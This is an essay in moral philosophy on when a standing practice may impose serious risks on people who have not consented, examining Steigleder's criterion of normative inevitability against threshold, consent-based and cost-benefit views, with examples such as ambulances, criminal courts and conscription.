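# When Preventing a Greater Risk Justifies Imposing One on People Who Have Not Consented

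## Why risks imposed without consent need a justification

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with actions that may or may not harm other people. Someone who drives to work risks injuring pedestrians along the way, though almost every journey harms no one. Building a power station imposes similar risks on a larger scale. Moral philosophers long concentrated on actions with known outcomes and left uncertainty to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. The American philosopher Robert Nozick helped to change that in 1974 by asking how a theory of individual rights could account for actions that only might cause harm, a question that has proved hard to answer.

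Klaus Steigleder, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, has argued that a firm, a government or a whole society may sometimes expose people to a serious danger they never agreed to in order to prevent a greater danger to them. He argues this within a theory that gives every person strong rights against others. The reasons for thinking that risks imposed without consent are wrong help explain why such a theory needs this exception.

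### Risk, risk imposition and consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five widely used technical meanings of the word "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the event's expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of its severity. The expectation value became the standard sense in many disciplines after the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants. In this sense, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten people is a risk of 0.01 deaths.

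Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, uses "risk" broadly to mean a realistic possibility of harm, whether or not anyone can state its probability as a number. Decision theorists would call many such cases "uncertainty" and keep "risk" for known probabilities. The broad sense suits moral questions better, because precise and reliable probabilities are rare outside games of dice and cards. People mostly have to decide what they owe each other using rough estimates such as "quite improbable" or "more likely than not".

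A risk imposition is an action or practice that creates or increases a possibility of harm to someone else. The person who acts is the agent, and the person who faces the possible harm is the recipient. Steigleder concedes to the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that this picture is a little one-sided, since a pedestrian helps to create the danger of a road accident by being on the street. But the pedestrian usually has a right to be there, and the driver's action makes the street dangerous, so the moral question is about what the agent does.

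Whether people may impose a new risk on others is a different question from whether public authorities should spend money on removing arsenic from drinking water or making railways safer. Steigleder's chapter in *Rights-Based Ethics* (2026) distinguishes such "risk choice", which ranks existing dangers, from "risk creation", which introduces new ones. Cost-benefit analysis may help with the ranking, but it does not follow that it can determine which new dangers people may create for others.

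Someone who knows what a risk involves and freely accepts it normally has no complaint against whoever imposes it. But free acceptance is harder to define than it seems. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation over imminent death gives the surgeon valid permission, since the surgeon did not cause the emergency. A worker with a family to feed may choose just as rationally to breathe toxic fumes rather than lose a job. Steigleder denies that this choice gives the employer a right to expose the worker, especially where protective measures would be easy to take.

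Requiring actual consent from everyone put at risk would block many ordinary and useful activities. Informed consent works in medicine because one identifiable person bears most of the risk and can be asked. It gives a single patient or research participant a veto over some interventions, even against the wishes of many others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes. But a driver who enters a town puts everyone in it at slight risk, so if everyone's actual consent were required, any one resident could keep every car out. The other residents could likewise block whatever that resident wanted to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as "a society of stalemates". *Risk Ethics*, an older encyclopedia entry, gives the example of an industrial plant that a region needs but whose emissions may disturb the people living nearby. A few objectors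 could block the plant to the detriment of everyone else.

Often an agent cannot ask for consent. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pointed out that an agent may know that an act will hurt someone but have no way to find out whom. In other cases the agent could find out, but only through a ruinously expensive survey of everyone who might be hurt. Nozick saw no good reason to distinguish sharply between consent that is impossible to get and consent that is extremely expensive to get. If the great benefits of an act can excuse the agent from asking in one case, they may also excuse the agent in the other.

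### The problem of paralysis

Where consent cannot be obtained, people's right not to be harmed seems to imply a right not to be put at risk of harm. That right would correctly forbid playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. If it were strict, however, it would also forbid almost everything else people do, because driving, cooking, keeping a dog and walking downstairs in company all carry some small chance of injuring another person. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

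The natural repair is a threshold below which a risk violates no one's rights, and Nozick asked where it could lie. A fixed probability will not do, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bruise is trivial and the same chance of death is not. So let the line depend on expected harm. Multiply the probability *p* of a harm by its size *h*, and count the act as a violation if the product reaches some fixed value *v*:

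*p* × *h* ≥ *v*

The threshold *v* is hard to choose. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Since the theft is a certain loss (*p* = 1), *v* cannot exceed the harm of losing a penny. Suppose, for illustration, that a death is as harmful as losing ten million dollars, or a billion pennies. Any act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then reaches the threshold. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, puts the chance that a person making toast will start a fire and kill a neighbour in the order of one in billions. A threshold low enough to forbid stealing a penny therefore comes close to forbidding making toast, and raising it enough to allow ordinary driving would also allow the theft.

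The threshold view also faces counterexamples that do not involve pennies. Suppose the threshold for a risk of death is one in 500,000. An agent takes 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, puts one bullet into one of them, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000, so on the threshold view the agent has violated no right. Smith argues that the act still has every mark of a violation: a bystander may use force to stop it, the state may punish it, and no amount of fun for the agent would excuse it.

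A threshold also makes harm look better when the agent spreads it thinly. In a case that goes back to McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, and that later writers have adapted, a landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. The landowner can tip it into a pond shared with one neighbour, who then faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river with a million people downstream, each of whom faces a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold anywhere between those two figures condemns the pond and clears the river. Yet the expected number of victims is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river, and if the individual risks are independent the chance that the river harms at least one person is

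1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

McKerlie thought that Nozick's own argument could be answered, but that a rights theory still could not handle risk because of its basic nature. Such a theory tests each action against the claims of individuals, one at a time, and a danger to a crowd may be very small for each person in it. Steigleder lists McKerlie and the philosopher J. E. J. Altham, who wrote on the subject in 1984, among those who hold that the problem has no solution.

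Nozick raised the possibility that any line along the scale of probability will look arbitrary, and that a better theory would begin from considerations "perpendicular" to that scale. Such a theory might forbid one act and permit another whose expected harm is greater. In 1974 he knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

### Adding up benefits and costs

The opposite of a rights-based answer is that a risk is justified whenever its total benefits exceed its total disadvantages. This avoids paralysis, because the pleasure of a piece of toast easily outweighs a one-in-a-billion chance of a fire, and it removes the need for the threshold that troubled Nozick. Utilitarians normally deal with risk this way, choosing the option with the highest expected utility, and much official risk analysis follows the same logic. *Risk Ethics* calls it the collectivist principle: exposing a person to a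 risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who receives the benefit.

Maximising expected utility is difficult to defend here because it counts harms equally no matter who bears them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so anyone who maximises expected utility must expose the one person. Many people would rather spread the risk. Their preference may be mistaken, but it is hardly unreasonable, and a method that considers only totals cannot take it into account. Such a method also does not distinguish between taking a risk for some gain and making a stranger take it.

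Nozick gives a milder example, the noise that aircraft inflict on the houses around an airport. If the passengers gain more than the neighbours lose, that may be a reason to let the aircraft fly, but it does not settle whether the neighbours, the taxpayers or the passengers should bear the loss. Nozick thought it fairest for those who benefit to pay, where feasible.

The opposite extreme is to accept a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who faces it. *Risk Ethics* calls this the individualist principle and objects that it lets minorities block social progress, which is also the problem with the consent veto. A workable ethics of risk has to fall between these principles. It needs to give each person exposed to a risk a complaint that isn't overridden just because other people's gains add up to a large enough sum, without forbidding everyday activities.

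### How a risk can wrong someone who stays unharmed

A more basic doubt about rights against risks concerns what a person exposed to a risk has lost if no harm results. Fear is a poor answer, because people often do not know about the risk, and those who do may be alarmed out of all proportion to it. A right that depended on fear would protect nervous people better than calm ones and would not protect people who were unaware of the risk.

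Perry argued that a risk as such is not a harm. In Perry's example, a certain dose of an airborne toxin makes 25 percent of the workers who breathe it severely ill. In a deterministic world, each worker either has the bodily traits that allow the toxin to act or lacks them. The 25 percent figure therefore describes the class of workers and what people know about it, but adds no further fact about any single worker.

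Steigleder draws a different conclusion from the same ignorance. Neither the employer nor the workers can tell who has the fatal traits, so any worker might have them, and the employer has to treat the exposure as a danger to each. With enough workers, it is also practically certain that some will fall ill. If susceptibility is independent from person to person, the chance that all of twenty workers escape is 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 percent. An employer who has a duty to every worker not to damage their health cannot fulfil it by pointing out that nobody yet knows which workers will fall ill.

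Imposing a risk can be wrong even if the danger turns out never to have existed. Steigleder gives the example of two people who enter a room and find a pistol on a table. Neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, one of them picks it up, aims at the other and pulls the trigger, but the magazine proves to be empty. In hindsight, a shot was never possible. The act was still wrong, and it would have been wrong even if the other person had been looking away. We should judge the act by what a reasonable person had to assume beforehand, since nobody can act on knowledge that comes later. This is judgement ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome, as opposed to judgement ex post, by what then happens to them.

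The pistol example is persuasive partly because the rival view is so unattractive. Some utilitarians have held that an act is right if its actual outcome is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this view to an engineer who sends a heavy load over an unreinforced bridge with a 50 percent chance of collapse. On this view, the decision was right if the bridge holds. Few people will accept that about the bridge, and fewer still about the pistol. The pistol example does not settle how much evidence makes a danger "realistic", and Steigleder does not try to define a reasonable assumption.

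Philosophers have proposed other accounts of what is wrong with imposing a risk:

- Claire Finkelstein counts a heightened chance of harm as itself a kind of harm, and Steigleder agrees for some cases, such as passengers on an aircraft that takes off with a known technical defect.
- Perry derives the wrong from a secondary interest: because people have a strong interest in not suffering harm, they also have one in not facing the risk of it.
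- John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy and compares risks to hidden traps, which narrow the range of safe paths open to a person whether or not the person knows of them. Steigleder objects that the toxin closes no path for a worker who happens to be immune, and that open holes in a pavement also narrow one's path without violating any right, provided the builders have fenced them off.

McCarthy (1997) makes the bolder claim, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, that people have a right against every risk of harm, however small. This need not lead to paralysis, because an agent may infringe the right when doing so brings enough good. The good required rises with the burden on the person put at risk, which McCarthy measures by multiplying each harm by its probability. A 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm therefore weighs as much as a 0.01 chance of a hundred-unit harm or the certainty of a one-unit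 harm. An ordinary drive needs little justification, but speeding needs a stronger one, such as getting an injured passenger to hospital.

This avoids paralysis but weakens rights. If making toast infringes the rights of everyone next door, and liking toast is enough to justify making it, then a right offers little protection. Smith takes up this objection, which others have called the "cheapening of rights". A good theory should probably hold that some risks do not count against the agent in the first place, rather than declare every risk an infringement and then excuse most of them.

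### A-risks and R-risks

Steigleder's theory depends on a view of what rights protect that comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* appeared in 1978. In the revised version of Gewirth's argument presented in *Rights-Based Ethics*, anyone who acts pursues some end and regards it as worth pursuing. Such a person must then also value whatever is necessary for acting and for acting successfully: freedom, life and bodily and mental integrity, security against theft and deception, and goods such as education and self-esteem. Because other people could destroy these things and are able to refrain, each agent must claim a right to them and grant the same right to all other agents, who are in the same position. Everyone has these rights equally, but a right ranks higher the more indispensable its object is in the situation, so a starving person's right to life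 can take precedence over the right of someone with plenty of food to keep all of it. The rights include claims to help when the helper can give it without a comparable sacrifice, as when someone on the bank can throw a rope to a drowning swimmer, and claims to effective protection by institutions. Critics dispute whether the argument succeeds as a proof, but Steigleder frames the theory of risk so that someone who accepts equal, ranked rights on other grounds can use it too.

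Everyone has equal rights to the conditions of action, and everyone is sometimes an agent and sometimes a recipient. A general ban on imposing risks would protect people as recipients but severely restrict them as agents, and a general permission would do the reverse. The theory therefore requires a judgement of proportion, which divides risks into two kinds. An A-risk is one that an agent may impose because forbidding it would restrict the agent too much. An R-risk is one that recipients normally have a right not to have imposed on them, because allowing it would endanger them too much. In the 2012 paper, Steigleder called these F-risks and W-risks, for freedom and well-being. The later letters stand for agent and recipient, according to whose rights settle the matter. The boundary between the two kinds has stayed roughly the same.

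Some A-risks are trivial. If the worst that can happen is a scratch, the person put at risk loses less from it than everyone would lose from having to avoid every chance of a scratch. Steigleder, with some hesitation, extends this to the risk of infecting others with a heavy cold, because a duty of strict isolation would usually be a greater burden than the illness it prevents. A risk of damage also counts as trivial if the agent can and will make good the damage in full, so one may drink coffee over a borrowed paperback but not over an irreplaceable signed first edition. In all these cases, the risk must not be part of the point of the action, as it would be in a game whose thrill lies in the chance of hurting someone.

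The more important A-risks involve death or severe injury. A person on a staircase may stumble, fall on someone below and kill them. Yet people can use stairs with enough care to be confident that this will not normally happen, leaving only a residual risk, such as a sudden heart attack. Similarly, traffic rules, technical standards and attention allow careful drivers to be sufficiently sure of not causing an accident, although some chance of losing control remains. *Rights-Based Ethics* gives two reasons for permitting such residual risks. Allowing people to act in a risk-controlling way greatly widens what every agent can do, and it does not disadvantage any person or group identifiable beforehand.

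A driver who races through a town while reading messages imposes an R-risk, even in the same car and on the same street where careful driving would impose an A-risk. An employer who exposes workers to the toxin also imposes an R-risk, because the possible harm is grave and nobody involved can keep it from those who are susceptible. The 2012 paper also counts as R-risks dangers that appear controllable but would harm a great many people at once if control failed. It classifies the accident risk of careful driving as an A-risk, but the damage to health from the exhaust of all cars together as an R-risk, to which each driver contributes and which no driver can control alone.

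The division deals fairly well with the cases that the threshold could not handle. The man with 100,000 revolvers threatens a life and could remove the danger by looking into the chamber, but doesn't, so his act is forbidden however many revolvers he buys. The chemical in the river is a grave and uncontrolled danger to each person downstream, and spreading it over a million people does not bring it under control. Making toast with a sound appliance while keeping an eye on the kitchen is an A-risk. In each case the answer depends on how grave the harm is and what the agent does to prevent it. Nozick had something close to this in mind when he spoke of considerations perpendicular to probability.

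Probability still matters. A driver has to be "sufficiently" sure of not hitting anyone, and how sure that is must depend in part on how often careful drivers hit people. *Rights-Based Ethics* accepts that some cases will be unclear and that different societies may settle them differently. It claims only that the theory identifies the clear cases and reduces the number of unclear ones. This claim is modest, but competing proposals either fail on the clear cases or give rights very little weight.

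When it is uncertain whether an agent may impose a risk at all, the agent bears the burden of argument. Steigleder explains this by a difference in power, since the agent can decide whether to act while the recipient can only undergo what follows. Protecting recipients is therefore the default, and anyone who wants to impose an R-risk needs a sufficient reason.

Many R-risks, however, come from practices that the recipients themselves depend on. Modern technologies and ways of organising the economy give people heated homes, reliable food and shelter from natural dangers. They also expose people to serious harms that no individual can control, and nobody could get everyone's consent to these risks. Banning R-risks without exceptions would therefore bring back the problem of paralysis, this time for whole societies. The word "normally" in the definition of an R-risk allows for exceptions,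 such as the one Steigleder proposes for practices that avert still greater risks. But the definition leaves open how far these exceptions extend, and what could justify imposing an R-risk when the recipients have not consented and the agent cannot bring the danger under control.

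## The criterion and its place among other justifications

Steigleder calls his exception the criterion of normative inevitability. A risk is normatively inevitable if there is no morally acceptable way to avoid it, even though avoiding it is usually physically possible. A country could close its power stations and courts, for example, but if that exposed its people to worse dangers, the risks that power stations and courts bring would be normatively inevitable. Steigleder has reworded the criterion since 2012, and the changes affect which practices satisfy it.

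### Three versions of the criterion

In the 2012 paper, Steigleder held that a practice may permanently impose R-risks if it helps prevent greater risks that only "risk-bearing courses of action" can prevent. The risky actions must be an essential or at least a normal part of a social practice, and everyone involved must have reason to expect that the practice will either prevent greater risks or protect their rights better. He added that the practice must leave each affected person's rights better protected despite the risk, and that society must act as an insurer for those who come to harm. Nobody may endanger some people merely to lower other people's risks or improve their opportunities.

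In *On the Criteria of the Rightful Imposition of Otherwise Impermissible Risks* (2018), Steigleder applied the criterion to risks that normally accompany certain technologies, technical systems and forms of social organisation. He considered such risks acceptable if the technology or form of organisation helps to avert "even greater risks to all affected". In the 2026 chapter he kept this phrase almost unchanged, but added that other means must be unable to avoid the greater risks "(as reliably or effectively)" and specified that the greater risks must themselves be R-risks.

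The reference to all affected people therefore predates the 2026 version, and the idea behind it was there from the start. Its place in the criterion still matters. The main sentence of 2012, without the discussion that follows it, would allow a fertiliser factory that saves a city from famine to poison a village that grows its own food.

The treatment of alternatives changed more. Suppose every method of averting a danger carries some risk, and one kills ten people a year while another kills one. Read literally, the 2012 sentence permits both, because only risk-bearing action can prevent the danger. Steigleder could exclude the deadlier method by a general rule he mentions in the same paper, the preference for the lesser risk. Under the 2026 wording, the criterion itself includes a comparison between a practice and all other means of averting the danger. But the words in brackets also help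 the practice's defenders, because a safer method that works slightly less well no longer counts as a full substitute.

The earlier version was also broader, because a practice could pass by protecting people's rights better, even if nobody could name a particular danger that it averted. Steigleder's main example in 2012 was the market economy, which protects rights chiefly by making a society richer (he grants that this is controversial). He still defends markets in this way in 2026, so he presumably counts the loss of such protection as a greater R-risk, and his view probably hasn't changed with the wording.

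### The conditions a practice must meet

Together, the three versions yield five conditions:

1. The risk is an essential or normal part of a standing practice, technology or form of organisation (the practice condition).
2. The practice averts risks greater than those it imposes (the greater-risk condition).
3. No safer means would avert those greater risks as reliably or effectively (the necessity condition).
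4. Every affected person, and not only the group as a whole, is better protected than at the baseline, the situation without the practice (the each-person condition).
5. The community helps the people whom the practice harms (the assistance condition).

A practice has to meet all of these conditions. It may avert far more harm than it causes and still fail because a safer method exists, or because the people it endangers are not the people it protects. The assistance condition comes from the 2012 paper and is missing from the shorter statements. Steigleder defends it by arguing that everyone benefits from the practice but only some people are harmed. The promise of help also protects people from ruin, so it is part of the better protection the practice is supposed to bring.

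### Consent and the priority of more important rights

Normative inevitability is one of several reasons that can permit an R-risk. In 2012 Steigleder listed it alongside the consensus of the people affected and the priority of more fundamental rights over less fundamental ones. By 2018 he had replaced the priority of rights with three criteria that were more exact, bringing the total to five justifications.

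Steigleder uses "consensus" to mean free and informed consent that those affected give directly and explicitly. The agent still has obligations after they agree. Suppose an employer has taken every possible safety measure, some exposure to a chemical remains, and a worker accepts it in return for higher pay. The employer must still make sure that the worker and the worker's family will receive support if the worker falls ill. If the work serves the public, society shares this responsibility. Consensus can also permit a risk that protects nobody from a greater danger, as when a stunt performer lets a colleague set off an explosion nearby for a film.

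The priority of rights is easiest to see where infringing a right would be permissible even if the infringement were certain. In an example from McCarthy, someone suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to survive and takes it from the ample supply of a person who is away on holiday. The taker owes compensation but has done nothing wrong. Steigleder's ranking of rights gives the same result. It follows that people may also risk damaging property to save a life.

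Cases in which a certain infringement would be wrong are harder. Nobody may kill one innocent person to save another, but it is less clear whether one may expose somebody to a small chance of death in order to save another person. In 2012 Steigleder thought this conceivable, "at least theoretically". In 2018 he defended three criteria for situations in which basic harms, such as death or severe injury, are at stake:

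- Imposing a mere risk of a basic harm may be preferable to inflicting it for certain. Suppose the brakes of a lorry fail and the driver can steer only into a man on the pavement or into a shed that is probably empty. The driver should choose the shed.
- An agent may impose a risk of basic harm on one person if this is the only way to prevent a risk of even greater harm to another. A rescuer might, for instance, have to risk crushing one person's leg to keep someone else from drowning.
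- An agent may impose a small chance of grave harm on one person if this is the only way to spare another a high chance of grave harm. Suppose an explosive charge would free a trapped miner who will otherwise almost certainly die, with one chance in ten thousand of killing a miner in the next tunnel.

In all these cases the person who bears the risk may gain nothing from it. The man in the shed does not benefit if the lorry takes that course, and the second miner would be safer if nobody lit the charge. Normative inevitability is more demanding because it requires the practice to also protect the people it endangers.

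### Emergencies and standing practices

Permitting the endangerment of one person for another's benefit could make the each-person condition pointless. A government whose chemical plant failed that condition could reply that the plant prevents greater harm to other people. Steigleder prevents this by allowing such trade-offs only in particular emergencies. A practice that permanently exposes people to an R-risk to help certain others does not qualify.

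Steigleder's test case for emergencies is a parent who races to hospital with a severely injured child. He is inclined to think that the parent may break the speed limit only as far as they can still control the added danger of an accident. An ambulance may usually go faster, because its lights and siren warn other road users. But its driver, too, may accept a higher risk only in an emergency and only while keeping it under control. In Steigleder's terms, both drivers may impose a somewhat larger A-risk than usual, but neither may impose an R-risk.

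The 2012 answer is stricter than McCarthy's view, which can justify speeding to hospital. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 criterion, which allows imposing a small chance of grave harm on one person to spare another a probable grave harm. Pedestrians along the route face a small chance of death, and the child faces a large one. The two positions agree if an ambulance could reach the child in time, since racing through the streets is then not the only way to save the child. On a remote road with no ambulance, the 2018 criterion seems to permit some loss of control, and the 2012 answer looks too strict.

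The restriction to emergencies has a better foundation. Steigleder denies that anyone may sacrifice one person for another, or even for a large number of others. A single rescue can respect this limit because the risk will very probably come to nothing, while without the rescue somebody is almost certain to suffer. Repetition removes this excuse. Suppose each emergency run by an ambulance has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a bystander, and the ambulances of a country with ten million inhabitants make a million runs a year. The expected number of bystanders killed is ten, and if the runs are independent the chance that nobody dies is

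(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.005 percent.

Although each driver can truthfully say that their run will probably harm no one, the health ministry that organises the service cannot say this about a full year of runs.

If the drivers cannot control this danger, the service needs a different justification, which normative inevitability can supply. Suppose the ambulances save 5,000 lives a year. The average inhabitant then has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by an ambulance and a one-in-2,000 chance of being saved by one. People who live beside a hospital may face twenty times the average danger, or one in 50,000, but they still gain far more protection than they lose, so the service makes everyone safer despite the unequal risks.

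If the same ambulances drove the same routes but carried only subscribers, people who could not afford the subscription would bear the danger year after year for the sake of those who could. The total number of lives saved might hardly change, and any single run might still seem defensible. But the practice as a whole would endanger one group to help another, and under Steigleder's theory it would be impermissible unless the people without subscriptions agreed.

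### Criminal courts that convict the innocent

To make the criterion easier to use, Steigleder proposes an auxiliary rule. If the protection of people's rights justifies an institution, it also justifies the R-risks that come with the institution's existence. His examples are criminal courts and compulsory military service. He adds that anyone who justifies an institution must already take account of the risks of setting it up. The rule can therefore save people from repeating an argument about the institution, but it cannot replace that argument, and both examples still have to meet the five conditions.

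Criminal courts easily meet the practice condition. Witnesses make mistakes and evidence can be misleading, so any court that convicts guilty people will sometimes convict innocent ones. Courts also seem to meet the greater-risk condition, at least where they work reasonably well. Without courts, people would have little protection against violence except their own strength and the threat of revenge.

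The necessity condition justifies the risk of only some judicial errors. A higher standard of proof would protect more innocent defendants but would also free more offenders, and a court that never convicted anyone would avoid wrongful convictions but protect nobody from crime. Some errors are therefore unavoidable in any system of criminal law. Others result from hidden evidence or from defence lawyers who had no time to prepare. Steigleder requires precautions that reduce the risk of judicial error, so the criterion does not excuse mistakes that ordinary precautions would have prevented. The death penalty is also hard to justify under the criterion, because a state that can imprison dangerous offenders would have to show that executing them prevents a danger that imprisonment does not.

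Whether courts meet the each-person condition depends on where people live and how the police treat them. Suppose that criminal courts reduce the average resident's lifetime risk of being killed or gravely injured by violence from 6 to 2 percent, and that they wrongly imprison one resident in 2,000. If a long prison sentence is about as bad as a grave injury, the average resident gains a great deal. But suppose that in one district the police arrest people carelessly and rarely investigate crimes against residents, so the courts reduce the risk of violence there by only one percentage point and wrongly imprison 4 percent of residents. People in this district face more risk with the courts than without them. The system therefore fails the each-person condition until the state changes how it polices the district, even though abolishing the courts would be worse for nearly everyone else.

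The assistance condition requires the state to release and support people it has wrongly convicted. A court can do this for a prisoner (though it cannot return the lost years) but can do nothing for someone it has had executed.

### Compulsory military service

Steigleder argues that if citizens who are fit to serve have a duty to do so when their country has to defend itself, this duty also justifies the high risks of serving. Conscription is a standing institution, and defeat by a brutal invader may well be a greater danger than the war. The argument does not support conscription for a war of conquest, because such a war averts no greater risk to the people called up.

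Conscription may not meet even the necessity condition, because some countries can defend themselves with volunteers, perhaps by paying them better, or can rely on allies. One of the general rules Steigleder mentions gives priority to risks that people accept voluntarily over risks that others impose on them. A government that could recruit enough volunteers but preferred cheaper conscripts would have trouble showing that conscription was inevitable.

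The each-person condition is even harder to meet. Suppose a country has 20 million civilians and one million conscripts. If it surrendered, 2 percent of each group would die. If it fought, 0.2 percent of the civilians and 5 percent of the conscripts would die. Fighting would therefore reduce total deaths from 420,000 to 90,000, but it would raise each conscript's chance of death from 2 to 5 percent. The conscripts would face a greater danger so that others could face a smaller one, which the criterion seems to exclude.

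One reply is to judge the institution before anyone knows who will have to serve. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 21 million people would face a risk of about 0.43 percent if the country fights and 2 percent if it surrenders. But a draft usually takes young, healthy people, often only men, and a fit nineteen-year-old knows this when the war begins. The calculation fits better over a whole lifetime, if each generation takes its turn serving and is protected in its other years. It still does not cover people who are of draft age during the only war of the century.

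A second reply is that people have rights to more than survival. An occupier may take away their freedom, property and legal protection, and some conscripts may be better off facing a higher risk of death if it gives them a good chance of avoiding these losses. This argument fits the 2012 version of the criterion, which refers to better protection of rights, more easily than it fits a comparison of death rates. Whether the argument holds for every conscript depends on the occupier.

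Steigleder may not need either reply, because his argument starts from a duty to serve. Elsewhere in the same paper he describes the protection of rights as a task for the whole of society, which citizens must support according to their resources. His example of a resource is the ability to pay taxes, and physical fitness in wartime might be another. On this view conscripts must accept the danger because they owe a contribution, even if they don't personally gain from making it. This is a respectable argument for conscription, but it doesn't rest on normative inevitability. If it succeeds, the rule about justified institutions permits risks that the each-person condition would forbid.

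### The principle of preventing disaster

Another rights-based theory allows a similar exception. Song (2019), in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions*, defends the "Sophisticated High-risk Thesis" that imposing a high risk of harm on people infringes their rights but imposing a low risk does not. In Song's account, consent, the prevention of disaster, and reciprocity can each justify a highly risky action.

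The idea of preventing disaster resembles normative inevitability, since in both cases a grave danger is a reason for imposing a risk. But "disaster" suggests a minimum size for the danger, whereas Steigleder's criterion only compares two risks. For example, replacing a heating system that kills one user in 10,000 with one that kills one in 20,000 averts a greater risk without preventing anything people would normally call a disaster.

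Preventing disaster is also a natural reason to endanger people who gain nothing. Suppose engineers can save a city of a million people from a flood by opening a dam above a valley where 500 people live. The danger to the city is a strong reason to open the dam, whether or not this helps the valley. Normative inevitability cannot justify opening it, because doing so only endangers the people in the valley. Steigleder would have to treat the decision as an emergency trade-off, and even then the danger to the valley would have to be small or clearly less grave than the danger to the city. If the city planned to use the valley as an overflow basin every spring, the emergency argument would no longer apply either. The city would need the valley residents' agreement, or an arrangement that made them safer as well.

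Reciprocity, which Song treats as a separate principle, is closer to what Steigleder requires of a standing practice. In the 2012 paper, Steigleder rejects it as an explanation of why people may drive, because pedestrians and cyclists who do not drive impose no comparable risk on motorists, and because it is difficult to verify that all the different risks people impose on one another balance out. Yet his own criterion includes a related ideal, that the burdens of various risks should offset one another so that everyone faces a roughly equal amount over time. He in effect combines two considerations that Song keeps apart, since he holds that averting a greater danger is not enough unless the people who bear the risk share in the protection.

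The two theories also disagree about which risks need a justification. Song distinguishes between high and low risks, and McCarthy had argued against any such line. He held that his own sliding scale makes it unnecessary. He added that people who impose a very small risk sometimes owe compensation when it leads to harm, which is hard to explain if they infringed nobody's rights. Song considers the high-risk view better overall than McCarthy's. Steigleder partly avoids McCarthy's first objection, because he distinguishes risks by the gravity of the harm and the agent's control over it. The objection about compensation applies to him as well, since a careful driver who injures someone has imposed only an A-risk.

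### How easily people can abuse the criterion

Steigleder concedes that the criterion is difficult to apply and check, and therefore easier to misapply or abuse than other criteria. It is fairly simple to find out whether a patient agreed to an operation, but it is harder to check a claim that a power station averts greater risks than it imposes, because nobody can observe what would happen without the power station. The company or ministry that makes the claim often holds most of the evidence and has the most to gain if the claim is accepted.

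He replies that the possibility of abuse is a reason to make the criterion more specific, or to develop simpler tests for particular fields, but not an objection to the criterion itself. He suggests distinguishing a practice from the individual actions within it. For example, a market economy may need financial markets without needing every risky transaction in them. He also suggests asking in what sense someone claims a risk is inevitable. There may be no safer way to avert the greater danger, or a safer way may exist but would for now divert resources from more urgent tasks.

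The reply is sound, since a true principle does not become false when people misuse it. But Steigleder wants the criterion to guide societies, so it has to work even when the people applying it have an interest in the result. His suggestions differ in how much they help. Separating a practice from individual actions narrows what the practice's defenders can claim. The rule about justified institutions tends to widen it, because a ministry can present almost any danger as part of an institution that everyone agrees is necessary. By appealing to more urgent tasks, people can postpone a safety measure for decades unless someone sets a date for reviewing it.

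The theory already includes a stronger safeguard by placing the burden of argument on the agent. Under this criterion, the operator of a power station must show that it meets each of the five conditions, and the people living nearby do not have to prove that it fails one.

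## Comparing the risk imposed with the risk prevented

The greater-risk condition requires a practice to avert greater risks than it imposes. A vaccine that kills one recipient in a million but protects every recipient from a disease that would kill one in a hundred meets this condition on any reasonable measure of risk. Most technologies are harder to judge because they replace one kind of danger with another and often shift danger from some people to others.

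### What makes a risk greater

One risk may be greater than another because the possible harm is graver or more probable, threatens more people, or involves a more basic right. Graver harms usually involve more basic rights, since death is worse than a burglary and the right to life is more basic than the right to property, but this is not always so. A rich family whose holiday home burns down loses far more money than a poor family that loses its food budget for a month, but only the poor family cannot do without what it lost.

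Steigleder ranks rights by what they protect, starting with life itself, then conditions whose absence threatens life, and finally things a person can do without for a while. Lukas Meyer and Harald Stelzer, who defend a rival theory in *Rights-Based Ethics*, object that this ranking is too general to show where a particular right belongs. Listing basic needs such as food, shelter and health helps little, because people disagree about what to include. Meyer and Stelzer therefore propose defining a basic need as something a person cannot go without necessarily suffering serious harm, in the sense of impaired autonomy. This definition gives a reason for including or excluding an item, but autonomy comes in degrees and so, presumably, does the importance of what protects it.

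Ranking rights doesn't help when the same right is at stake on both sides. Knight, in *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice*, points out that theories based on fundamental interests run into difficulty when those interests require conflicting policies. If a dam protects some people's lives but endangers others', which risk is greater depends only on the number of people in each group and their probability of dying.

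A risk that is greater in one respect and at least equal in the others is greater overall. It is harder to tell which risk is greater when the graver harm is less likely. Suppose a water treatment removes a one-in-10,000 chance of death but brings a one-in-ten chance of a brief stomach upset. The treatment prevents the greater risk if death is more than 1,000 times as bad as a stomach upset, which few people would dispute. If it brings a one-in-1,000 chance of blindness instead, it prevents the greater risk only if death is more than ten times as bad as blindness, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Settling such cases requires knowing how much worse one harm is than the other.

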